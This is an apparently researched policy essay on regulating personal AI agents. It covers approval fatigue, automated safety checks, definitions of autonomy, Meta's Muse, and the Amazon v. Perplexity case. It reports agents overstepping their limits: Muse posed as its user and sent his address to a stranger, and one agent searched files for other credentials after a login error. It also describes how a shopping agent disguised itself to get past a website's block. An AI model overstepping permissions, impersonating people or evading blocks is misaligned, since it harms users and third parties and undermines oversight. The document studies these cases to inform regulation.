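The wording of the requests may explain part of the difference between the two groups. Yan's participants read plain descriptions that named the amount, the recipient or the data involved, while programmers often see only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found 31 in which the approval request didn't tell the user enough. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. In 80 of the 290 reports, including a few of those 31, users had switched to approving everything automatically.

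In Yan's study, letting people write their own rules in advance stopped less overreach than asking them to approve each action. Another 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" 81% of the time, which postponed the decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Overall they blocked about 40% of it, compared with 60% for people without rules. Both groups felt equally in control. Yan added some participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison isn't fully randomized.

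Supervision can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web design in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But they focused on the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the rest of the page.

### When a machine checks better than a person

Anthropic calls the automated check in the table auto mode. A separate model reads the user's messages and the action the agent proposes, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user. Anthropic made this the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026, and in October announced that it would do the same in most of its Claude apps.

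In Anthropic's test, the arrangement with less human involvement stopped far more dangerous commands, which is evidence against the claim that risk rises as people give up control. But Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and its testers were not risking their own files. Its March figures were less favorable. The check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far, often because it treated a vague instruction such as "clean up" as permission for something drastic. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that even the better result leaves 11% of dangerous actions unblocked. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems.

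Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

Mitchell and colleagues' best evidence for human judgement is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and people discovered the error by comparing one warning system with another. They were checking a single alarm with very high stakes, whereas someone approving an agent's 60th command of the afternoon is handling a routine request without a second source to check. Approval steps should work best when they are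 rare, concern something serious and come with enough information to judge it. Anthropic has taken a step towards this with a "plan mode", in which the user edits and approves the whole plan before the agent starts.

Mitchell and colleagues also have a reply that doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. In their scheme, a person still decides which functions a multi-step agent has. An assistant that has no function for sending money can't send it, however tired its user is. Programmers seem to want similar limits on their own machines. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, which a personal agent usually needs, and 56.1% would never give it full administrator rights. The reply would also explain why Mitchell and colleagues draw the line at writing code, since an agent that can write and run any program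 can build a function that its developer left out.

### Coding agents already write and run code

In Mitchell and colleagues' table of levels, a fully autonomous agent is one in which the "model creates & executes new code". Read literally, the proposal would forbid ordinary programming tools that many people already use. Claude Code, one of several such products, writes programs and runs them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and that the share of projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

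The fuller definition adds the words "beyond predefined constraints", but these are too vague to use in a law. A developer can run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can write and run new code but can't reach the internet or the user's other files. If any constraint is enough, however, almost no product is fully autonomous, and a company could comply by forbidding its agent one trivial action. A usable law would have to specify which constraints count. Blocking the agent's access to the network or to passwords, for example, would be specific enough to inspect.

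Users can also change a product's level of autonomy. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off. A ban on developing fully autonomous agents would have to either forbid the product because of how those users run it or require its maker to remove that option.

The definition also leaves out many systems that could do harm. The restaurant assistant that makes 50 fake reservations, for example, needs only a booking tool and a user who goes along with it, so it would count as a multi-step agent rather than a fully autonomous one.

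Full autonomy can also be defined by who sets the goals. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to a system that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. A coding agent that spends all night on what its user asked for wouldn't count. This definition is closer to what worries most people about autonomous machines, but an inspector would find it harder to apply. One agent in Anthropic's records met a login error and began searching files for other credentials. It was still pursuing the user's goal, but through a subgoal that nobody had given it. A law using this definition would need to specify whether such a subgoal counts as the agent's own objective.

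### Work that nobody watches

Some tasks are worth giving to an agent only if nobody has to supervise it. Nuro, a company quoted in Anthropic's announcement, runs research agents overnight and has finished code to review in the morning. Anthropic also reports that business users in auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. But the more productive teams may have been the first to turn it on, so auto mode may not account for the whole difference.

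Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, suggest that people could even make the result worse when the information is too complex for them to follow, because each intervention adds errors the agent would have avoided. They think an agent that takes no input from its user may also be justified in a closed environment, where its actions can't affect the outside world. In most other cases, they think the risks may outweigh the benefits.

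Nuro's practice suggests a compromise. Its agents work alone at night, but a person reviews their code before the company uses it. The work has to be uninterrupted, but it can still be checked before it affects other people. For the trip to Lisbon, an assistant could compare 500 hotels overnight without asking anything and still wait for approval at breakfast before paying. This won't work for tasks in which every step affects other people, such as negotiating by email. Supporters of a rule that requires supervision ought to admit that it would take away much of the benefit of using agents for those tasks.

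### Three other places to draw the line

Feng and colleagues at the University of Washington define an agent's autonomy by what is left for the user to do. The user can be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help, while an observer can only watch and press an emergency off-switch. The agent in their running example has the same model and tools whichever role the user has. It can run code in every case, so that ability doesn't determine its level of autonomy. The developer chooses the level and can give a powerful agent a low one.

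One proposal is to issue certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working agent, with evidence of how it behaves, to an outside body such as a government institute. Testers would first run the agent on a set of tasks without human help. If it reached the required score, it would count as fully autonomous. If not, they would add human approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it passed.

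A regulator could run this test today, at some expense, but it partly measures competence. A clumsy agent that never consults anyone would fail the first round, and might be assigned a lower autonomy level than a skilled agent with the same freedom. Certificates would also need renewal whenever the model, the tools or the setting changed, and companies change their agents often. Feng and colleagues themselves ask how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" by approvers. Unless someone solves that problem, an agent certified to need approval may in practice run unsupervised.

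Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, would look inside the model instead. By agency they mean three tendencies: holding to fixed preferences, operating without checking in, and persisting with a goal despite obstacles. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, and researchers can train a simple statistical test, called a probe, to read a property from them. Boddy and Joseph want to build probes for each tendency and then use them to turn it up or down. If *h* is the list of numbers at some point in the model and *v* is the direction that goes with, for example, persistence, the software would replace *h* with

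*h* + α*v*

and adjust α until the probe showed the desired level. Regulators could then set different limits for different industries, insurers could charge more for high-agency systems, and a legal ceiling could stop the development or release of anything above it.

If it worked, this method would be harder to fool than a test of behaviour, because an agent that acts cautiously only when tested might still be detectable from its internal state. But Boddy and Joseph present it as a plan that still needs testing. Earlier researchers had used the method to read and alter a model's representation of its user, such as the user's age or education, which is very different from measuring how persistently an agent pursues a goal over days. Boddy and Joseph hope to define a unit that means the same in every model. Until someone shows that it does, a legal ceiling of, say, 0.6 would have no fixed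 meaning. A regulator would also need access to the inside of each company's models. Open-weight models provide that access, but anyone who has the weights can also easily turn the setting back up.

The simplest thing to measure is how long an agent acts before a person steps in. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes a cap on the number of consecutive actions. Osogami, a researcher at IBM, is mainly concerned with human extinction and with long-term planning agents, which some researchers want to ban outright. He argues that developers can remove actions that are dangerous by themselves, but nobody can be sure that a sequence of thousands of individually harmless actions is safe. If evidence shows that every sequence of up to 99 actions carries very low risk, the regulator would allow 100. Allowing 101 would require new evidence about sequences of 100. He intends this staged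 permission to slow things down.

Developers would file a list of the actions their agent may take, the cap, how actions count towards it, and evidence that sequences shorter than the cap are safe. Only actions with effects outside the system would have to count, such as contacting a person or using another company's service. The agent would keep its own count and stop at the cap. An inspector could compare that count with the agent's logs, which makes this the easiest of the three proposals to check. The cap also directly limits how far errors can build up between checks. If each step is 99% accurate, an agent with a cap of 20 has an 82% chance of reaching the next check without a mistake.

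But the number of actions is a crude measure of danger, as Osogami accepts. One transfer can empty a bank account, while 500 price comparisons do no harm. Agents that run code bring back the problem that Mitchell and colleagues started from, because a single action can run a program that does a thousand things. Several agents can also split a task so that each stays under its cap. Osogami would count their actions together, but has no solution for agents that end up cooperating by chance. Someone who runs free software such as OpenClaw at home could also avoid the cap by removing the counter.

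Evidence of safety is also hard to get, at least for the catastrophes he has in mind. If 3,000 runs pass without a catastrophe, the 95% confidence upper limit on the rate is still about 1 in 1,000. That might be acceptable for wrong hotel bookings, but not for human extinction. For personal agents, a cap on actions that spend money, send messages or delete data looks more useful than a cap on all actions.

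Osogami's rule lets an agent that reaches its cap continue under a person's careful supervision, so the cap would be almost meaningless if that person approved requests without reading them. A regulator could measure this supervision directly by planting dangerous requests among ordinary ones in a test environment, as Anthropic's vendor did, and requiring the user and any automated check together to stop a set share of the dangerous ones. The test would cover only dangers the testers had thought of, but it wouldn't require anyone to agree first on what full autonomy means.

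## Meta's Muse and the claim that existing law is enough

A legal cap on an agent's actions, or a certificate of its autonomy, would need new legislation, but UK regulators hold that the laws on privacy, shopping, payments and online safety already cover personal agents, however autonomous they are. In November 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, began selling a personal agent in the UK.

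### From the launch to a doorstep in Toronto

Meta announced its agent, Muse, on September 8, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported, and released it first in North America. People can message Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp, and it can fill in forms, book travel and negotiate for them, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). It keeps working after they close the app, and most uses are free. People had downloaded it 3 million times by late September, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026).

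Meta promises that users stay in control. Muse checks with them before "sensitive actions"; Meta's two examples are sending an email and making a purchase. A separate program called the Sentinel controls whether anything Muse does can reach the internet, and prompts the user for permission when needed. Muse can pay with a single-use card number, which keeps the real card details hidden. Meta also says it doesn't share conversations with its advertising systems, though users have to opt out if they don't want their conversations used to train its models.

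Bot Mutiny, again drawing on the Guardian, describes what happened when Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day in late September. A man named Usman, who thought throughout that he was talking to Robb, asked whether a keyboard was still for sale. Muse answered at once that it was. They agreed on a price, and Muse sent him Robb's address. Usman drove over with his wife and daughter and texted that he had arrived. Muse replied "yep I'm here!", but Robb was out. Usman gave up after 20 minutes, and an hour later he received an apology in Robb's name.

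Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* that Robb complained that Muse had accepted a lowball price and told him about the sale only late that night. David Singleton, who works on Muse, replied that whenever the team had looked into similar reports, Muse had followed instructions and asked for permission. Robb insists that it didn't ask him about this sale until the buyer was already at the building. Muse wrote "I never asked for consent", but this proves little because a language model can produce a convincing apology whether or not it fits the facts. The messages to Usman, which the Guardian reviewed, are better evidence.

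The two sides may be closer than they sound. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that Robb had typed in his address as the pickup location, and that he says a standing Marketplace setting allowed Muse to reply to buyers. He expected it to ask again before anyone came to his home. Muse may well have had permission to answer messages, but the setting did not distinguish between telling a buyer that a keyboard was available and sending a stranger to his home. Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*, treated the case as a question of how much access agents should have, but Robb's problem had at least as much to do with how much a single permission covered.

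The bungled sale shows that an agent can do something sensitive without sending an email or buying anything, but a single case can't show how often this happens.

### What the four regulators hold

The DRCF is a forum of four regulators. The Information Commission (ICO) enforces data protection law, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer and competition law, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) enforces financial rules, and Ofcom enforces communications and online safety law. On October 30, while Muse was still unavailable in the UK, the four regulators published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to personal agents.

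The DRCF's March paper gives the principle behind it, arguing that a company is no less responsible for obeying the law when its software acts with some autonomy. The regulators also wanted clear thresholds for when an agent must stop and ask for approval, but they offered the paper for discussion, not as policy.

On November 16 the DRCF regulators wrote to the Chancellor and three other ministers. Their joint letter (DRCF, 2026) set out what they expect of firms that bring personal agents to market. They also complained that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*).

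The regulators hold only that existing law applies to agents, which is a narrower claim than saying the law is enough. Whether the law prevents the harm, or provides compensation for it, depends on what each statute requires.

### One purchase under four laws

A woman in Leeds might ask Muse to replace her broken keyboard for under £80. Muse searches her email for the old receipt, compares four shops and pays one of them £74. All four regulators have some interest in these actions.

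| Law and regulator | Part of the purchase | What firms must do | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection (ICO) | Searching her email | Use only the data the task needs, and keep records that someone can trace | How much of a mailbox an agent "needs" |
| Consumer law (CMA) | Meta's claims about Muse, and the shop's about the keyboard | Describe the product honestly and offer fair terms | Who bears the loss if Muse misunderstands her |
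| Financial rules (FCA) | The £74 payment | Obtain her consent to the payment | Whether a general request counts as consent |
| Online safety law (Ofcom) | Comparing the shops, if that counts as search | Reduce the risk from illegal content and content that harms children | When an agent that mostly acts is still a search service |

Online safety law matters least here. Ofcom has treated AI tools that search several websites as search services since 2024, but the resulting duties concern problems such as fraud and child protection, so they don't help someone whose agent picked a bad keyboard.

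The difficulty is sharpest in payment law. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment firm must normally refund an unauthorised payment, meaning one the customer didn't consent to. Suppose Muse is told "replace my keyboard" and buys one with a French layout. If the instruction counted as consent, the customer can't claim a refund for an unauthorised payment, but if it didn't, the payment firm has to repay £74 for a mistake made by somebody else's software. The law firm Freshfields (2026) warns that payment firms' total exposure could be significant because agents can authorise payments quickly and widely, and it suggests that payment firms share the risk with developers by contract. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, listed consent among the biggest issues, "especially for multiple transactions", in a speech quoted by another law firm, Pinsent Masons.

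The customer in Leeds probably won't need any of this. The Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013 let her cancel most online purchases from a business within 14 days without giving a reason, so nobody has to decide whether she, Muse or the shop was at fault. This right works well for a keyboard, but it doesn't cover flights or a hotel booked for particular dates, so it wouldn't help with the trip to Lisbon. It also doesn't cover sales between private individuals, so in the UK it wouldn't have helped Usman if he had paid.

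Her mailbox also contains emails from other people. Data protection law largely exempts individuals who handle information for personal or household purposes, so the duties towards her correspondents fall on Meta. On the day Muse launched in the UK, the ICO reminded Meta in its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that "users and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. It is hard to see how someone who once emailed a friend about an illness would know that Muse was using their data, let alone control how it did so.

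### The UK launch

Muse went on sale in the UK on November 24. The regulators had been talking to Meta for several weeks by then, and the talks had some effect. The CMA (2026) announced that Meta had changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer to consumers, though it didn't identify the changes. It also said it expects anyone selling such an agent to warn customers about risks when they sign up and again while they use the product, and to explain what happens if they give the agent more access or autonomy. The terms shouldn't contain surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

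That last expectation would matter in a case like Robb's. If a company advertises an agent that asks before sensitive actions, and then relies on a broad setting the user once accepted, the company would have to show that the user understood the setting.

Meta has also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with the ICO, so that the regulator can examine the technology and users' reactions as Muse develops. The ICO did not say what Meta must report, or how often. Meta could presumably leave the scheme, in which case the ICO would keep its legal powers but lose an early view of problems that users may never notice. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published the same day, is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Six days later, the FCA said agents need clear limits to protect consumers and gave examples of good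 and poor practice, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026).

### Singapore's advice to users

Singapore took a different approach after Muse launched there. *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy* (Lee, 2026) reports that on November 6 three government agencies published an advisory addressed mainly to people who use agents. The agencies advise users to connect only the apps they need and to keep agents away from banking, government and healthcare accounts. They also recommend choosing one-time approval over "always allow", and setting permissions in the app because an agent may not consistently follow instructions typed into a chat. They add that users "remain responsible" for what their agents do and may be liable for it, depending on the law.

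Much of this is sound. One-time approval might have kept Usman at home, and a user can follow the advice today without waiting for a parliament to pass a law.

But it expects a lot from users. Robb reviews technology for a living, and he misjudged what one setting allowed. In Yan's experiment, participants who approved every action still let through 40% of the actions that went beyond their instructions. The advisory also tells users to check what data the provider collects, who receives it, how long they keep it and what happens after an account is disconnected, and few people will do that for a free app.

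The CMA gives users similar tips, including to start with the most limited mode, but it puts the duty on suppliers. It argues that they must understand the risks and act on them because they will always know far more than their customers about how an agent works. The single-use card number shows why that makes sense, since Meta and its payment partner built the precaution once and no customer has to remember to take it.

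Advice to users also doesn't protect people who aren't users. An agent with a long memory can build profiles of its user's contacts, as the Singapore agencies themselves point out, and those contacts can't change the agent's settings.

### What the EU's AI Act adds

The EU has privacy, consumer and payment laws much like the UK's, and in 2024 it added the AI Act, which takes effect in stages. The law firm Ashurst expects the growing divergence between UK and EU rules to matter a good deal to companies that operate in both. Dots are on sale in the EU, so the Act already applies to at least one major personal agent.

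| Part of the Act | Applies from | Effect on a personal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | February 2025 | Forbids deceptive techniques that lead people into significantly harmful decisions |
| Duties on makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 for new models | Requires documentation and, for the most powerful models, work to reduce large-scale risks |
| Duty to disclose AI | August 2026 | People who deal with the system must learn that it is AI, unless that is obvious |
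| Rules for high-risk systems, including human oversight | Originally August 2026; in 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027 | Little, unless the maker intends the agent for a listed use such as judging creditworthiness |

The ban on manipulation is narrow. It applies only when a system uses manipulative, deceptive or subliminal techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision. The person must then decide something they otherwise wouldn't have, and the decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban would cover an assistant that talks a confused pensioner out of her savings, but probably not one that quietly steers travellers to a partner airline at £15 extra, because £15 is hard to call significant harm.

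The Act's requirement for human oversight, its closest limit to an approval step, applies to high-risk uses such as recruitment, exam marking and credit scoring. Ordinary shopping and email aren't on the high-risk list, so the EU has no general rule that a personal agent must ask before it pays.

The duty to disclose is the most useful addition, as the Toronto sale shows. If Usman had been buying a keyboard in Dublin, a provider whose agent posed as the seller would probably have broken the law. The duty covers systems "intended to interact directly" with people, so a company might argue that its agent is meant to interact only with its user. That would be harder for Meta to argue, because it advertises that Muse negotiates on people's behalf. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

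The UK has no general duty of this kind. Its consumer law stops businesses from misleading customers, but Robb wasn't a business, and Usman wasn't buying anything from Meta. In 2024, Gabriel and colleagues left open whether an assistant that writes from its user's account must identify itself. A short label on each message would settle the question and burden almost no one, except perhaps users who would rather people didn't know an assistant was writing for them.

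### The case for relying on existing law

Existing law doesn't need a definition of an autonomous agent, so it avoids the difficulty Mitchell and colleagues had. The CMA can decide whether Meta misled its customers without knowing whether Muse writes its own code or how many actions it takes in a row. The same rule will cover next year's product, even if it works quite differently. A statute drafted in March 2026, when the regulators thought such agents were mostly theoretical, might already look dated.

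These laws also carry serious penalties. The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, and the ICO can fine it up to 4% or £17.5 million, whichever is higher. The prospect of enforcement presumably helped persuade Meta to change its terms before any British customers had signed up.

That episode weakens the common objection that general law applies only after someone has been harmed. Data protection law requires a company to assess the risks before it starts using personal data in a way that is likely to be high-risk, and to consult the ICO if it can't reduce those risks.

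Still, the CMA got its early talks because Meta told it about the launch. The regulators say other firms haven't been as open. No general rule requires a company to notify the CMA before it releases a personal agent, so a less cooperative firm could launch first and argue about its terms later.

### Where existing law falls short

After a launch, small losses can pile up for a long time before anyone acts. Suppose 10 million people each have an agent that does five important tasks a week, and it gets one in a thousand wrong. That makes 50,000 mistakes a week. At £20 each, they cost users £1 million a week, but hardly anyone sues over £20. A regulator can act for all of them at once if it finds out about the mistakes. The four UK regulators have opened an online form for people to report their experiences with agents, which should help with the mistakes that users notice.

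Responsibility ought to be easy to assign in the Toronto sale, since Meta supplied the model, the agent and the marketplace. Even so, it's unclear how much blame belongs to Robb, who turned on the setting, and how much to Meta, which let the setting cover so much. If the sale had been on another company's site, with a third company handling the payment, there would have been more parties to blame each other. In April the DRCF said that autonomous systems blur liability, consent and user control, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). The law firm Wiggin reports that the forum also thought agents were developing faster than anyone could check them, and suggested that companies release new abilities step by step so that somebody can monitor them. No law requires this kind of staged permission.

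Flexible rules can also be hard for honest firms to follow. In the DRCF's consultation, companies said privacy law was slow to work through, and the DRCF noted that start-ups and sole traders especially needed clearer guidance. Unlike Meta, a company of six people may be unable to afford weeks of meetings with four regulators, so it may guess what the law requires.

In *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, the American privacy group EPIC warns that the word "agent" suggests a duty to act in the user's best interest, but no such duty exists. A human agent, such as a solicitor who buys a house for a client, generally can't take a secret commission from the seller. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) finds that nothing requires the makers of AI agents to disclose conflicts of interest, and proposes a duty of loyalty, particularly in areas such as finance and healthcare. A draft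 US bill from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) would require consumer agents to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", roughly as a trustee must.

UK law covers more of this problem than EPIC's description suggests. A supplier that hides a commission may be leaving out key information, which consumer law forbids, and the FCA's Consumer Duty requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. But a company that makes a general shopping assistant may not count as a financial firm, and a commission disclosed deep in the terms could be lawful and still influence every purchase. A full duty of loyalty would need an exception for users who want their agent to wrong somebody else, such as the diner with 50 fake reservations. A rule that the agent must show any commission next to its recommendation would be easier to write and to check.

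EPIC also reports suspicions that Muse is mainly another way for Meta to collect personal data. Meta's promise about advertising answers part of this, and the company plans a version that encrypts everything with a key only the user holds. Meta can revise these limits because they are voluntary. The binding rule is that a company may use only the data its purpose requires, but that rule works badly when the purpose is to help with whatever matters to someone, because almost any email could be relevant.

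Some harms fall outside the four regulators' main concerns. Loosemore, a former deputy director of the UK's Government Digital Service, points out that ministers have published no position on agents that use public services for citizens. A mistaken benefits claim can do far more damage than a mistaken keyboard order, and the 14-day right to return purchases doesn't apply to it.

The financial authorities have gone furthest in admitting that their rules may need to change. In March the FCA committed to considering whether payments made by agents require new regulation, which Payment Expert (2026) called a notable step beyond applying existing frameworks. Breeden said more bluntly that the frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". A UK review summarised by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard recommends that people be able to give an agent limited authority that others can verify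 and the user can withdraw.

Britain's Direct Debit system has worked similarly for decades. A customer signs one instruction, a company may then collect varying amounts, and the bank must immediately refund in full any payment taken in error. Customers don't approve each payment, and they accept this because they know beforehand who will bear the loss. A comparable guarantee for agents would have to define what counts as an error when the software misinterprets its user, and that would probably require new rules.

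## Amazon's attempt to shut out Perplexity's shopping agent

Consumer law can protect the woman in Leeds once Muse has bought her keyboard, but first the shop has to let Muse in. Since late 2024 Amazon, which runs the world's largest online marketplace, has been trying to keep out shopping agents made by Perplexity, an American AI startup. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under laws against computer hacking. So far the courts have refused to enforce Amazon's limit, but they haven't ordered Amazon to let the agents in.

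### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser that runs on the user's computer, like Google Chrome, with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Suppose a user signs in to Amazon and asks the Assistant for a keyboard under $80. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains, the Assistant takes a screenshot of the browser and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, such as opening the second result. The browser follows the instruction, Amazon returns a new page, and the cycle repeats. On this account, all contact with Amazon comes from the user's browser, not from Perplexity's servers.

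The Assistant works inside the customer's account, where Amazon keeps her orders, addresses and payment details. Educated Guesswork, a technology blog, points out that a browser can only make purchases for someone by acting as that person, which requires a huge amount of trust. Acting as the customer also makes the Assistant hard for Amazon to spot. The most obvious way to spot it would be through the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends to each website to identify itself. Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal the Assistant, and Amazon says Comet identified itself as Chrome.

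### Why Amazon objected

Kaba (2025), a lawyer for Amazon, gave the company's account in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter to Perplexity's chief executive dated October 31. In November 2024 a Perplexity feature called "Buy with Pro" was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep its agents out of the store until the companies settled on terms. In August 2025 Amazon noticed Comet's agent and asked Perplexity to identify it. Perplexity refused, so Amazon put up a technical block. Within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version of Comet that got around the block.

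Kaba complained that Comet made shopping worse because it might miss the best price and didn't offer to add an item to a delivery already on its way. He also cited published reports that attackers could use prompt injection and phishing against Comet. He said Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for data security. Amazon had also spent money finding and blocking the agent, and then had to find and block it again.

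In a public statement, Amazon argued that apps that buy things for people should "respect service provider decisions whether or not to participate", as food-delivery apps do with restaurants. Perplexity called this bullying, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). The comparison fits Buy with Pro, where Perplexity placed the orders through its own accounts, better than it fits Comet, because someone who uses Comet on Amazon is already Amazon's customer.

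### The injunction that never took effect

Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, accusing it of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person, as Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal law, and a similar California law. Under the CFAA, Amazon has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained information from it, and that this caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

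On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains one side while the case continues. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data the agents had obtained. She followed an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which Jones Day reads as letting a site block another company even when the site's users have given that company permission. But as Ballard Spahr (2026) notes, the injunction never took effect, because Perplexity appealed and won a series of stays.

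### Who "accesses" a website

The appeal went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. On August 4 its three judges threw out the injunction. Their reasoning, as SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) sets it out, goes roughly like this:

1. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and "whoever" means a person or a company.
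2. The Assistant is a tool, however advanced, so it can't be the one that accesses Amazon.
3. To access a computer is to enter it. The customer does that, through her own browser and with the Assistant's help.
4. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions, which by themselves don't amount to entering Amazon's computers.
5. Amazon is therefore unlikely to prove that Perplexity accessed its computers at all.

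The judges added that courts should read an ambiguous criminal law in favour of the accused. If Perplexity's access to Amazon were a crime, its users might be guilty of helping. The judges doubted that Congress had meant to criminalise shopping with an AI browser. The California claim failed for the same reasons.

An injunction also requires a threat of irreparable harm, and the judges found Amazon's evidence of it weak. They thought customers who had a bad experience with the Assistant would blame the Assistant, since they had chosen to use it. According to MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban*, Perplexity had argued that Amazon showed no damage to its reputation even though the agent had been available for eight months before the injunction. Amazon had also offered only limited evidence of cybersecurity risk. Bristows, in *Agentic AI*, wonders whether the judges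 would have taken that risk more seriously if they had known about the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, which happened after the hearing.

On the public interest, Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". He was considering an order against conduct that was probably lawful under the two hacking statutes, and his statement does not establish a right to shop through an agent.

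The judges also didn't decide whether a customer's permission is enough to authorise an agent. They didn't need to, because they had found that Perplexity didn't access Amazon. At the hearing in June, they had pushed back on Perplexity's argument that a customer's permission is enough, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity's Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026).

The result depends heavily on how Perplexity built Comet. Ropes & Gray warns that a court may rule differently on an agent whose maker's servers contact a website directly. OpenAI's Dots run in the cloud, so they may fare worse in court than Comet. Prompt injection threatens the customer with either design.

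### What Amazon can still do

The court ruled only on the preliminary injunction and sent the case back to the district court. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the judges wrote, as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against what agents might do, according to *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (MLex, 2026). The court refused on September 10, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reported.

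Amazon could still bring a claim under contract law. In a footnote, the judges said their decision doesn't affect Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service. Such claims can succeed even when hacking claims fail. Ropes & Gray notes that the data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that copying public LinkedIn pages wasn't hacking, but a lower court later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

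Amazon may have trouble enforcing its terms against Perplexity. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that the rules on agents are addressed to Amazon's users, so any violation would be the customers'. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and published McCarthy's article on his blog, asks what the ruling means for those customers. If a court treats the user as the one accessing the site, that protects Perplexity but makes the user the natural person to sue. Amazon would presumably rather not sue people who are trying to buy from it, though it could close their accounts.

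Amazon could also claim trespass, which can cover interference with someone's computers. In 2000 a court ordered an auction-comparison service to stop searching eBay with a program that generated about 1.5% of the site's daily traffic. Three years later California's Supreme Court rejected a trespass claim by Intel over mass emails that hadn't damaged or impaired its servers. Amazon would probably need to show that Comet burdens its computers, and one customer's browser loading one page at a time may not do that.

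Amazon can also keep blocking agents by technical means, since the Ninth Circuit didn't order it to admit any. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September 21 Amazon had blocked Meta's Muse from its store and filed an amended complaint, alleging that Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. If the dispute is over whether those servers ever contact Amazon's, it challenges the fact on which the August ruling depended.

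### The argument for a right to use an agent

Lawmakers could decide the question anew, however the courts interpret the 1986 statute. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026), published a few weeks before the ruling, argues that they should and proposes three principles to guide them.

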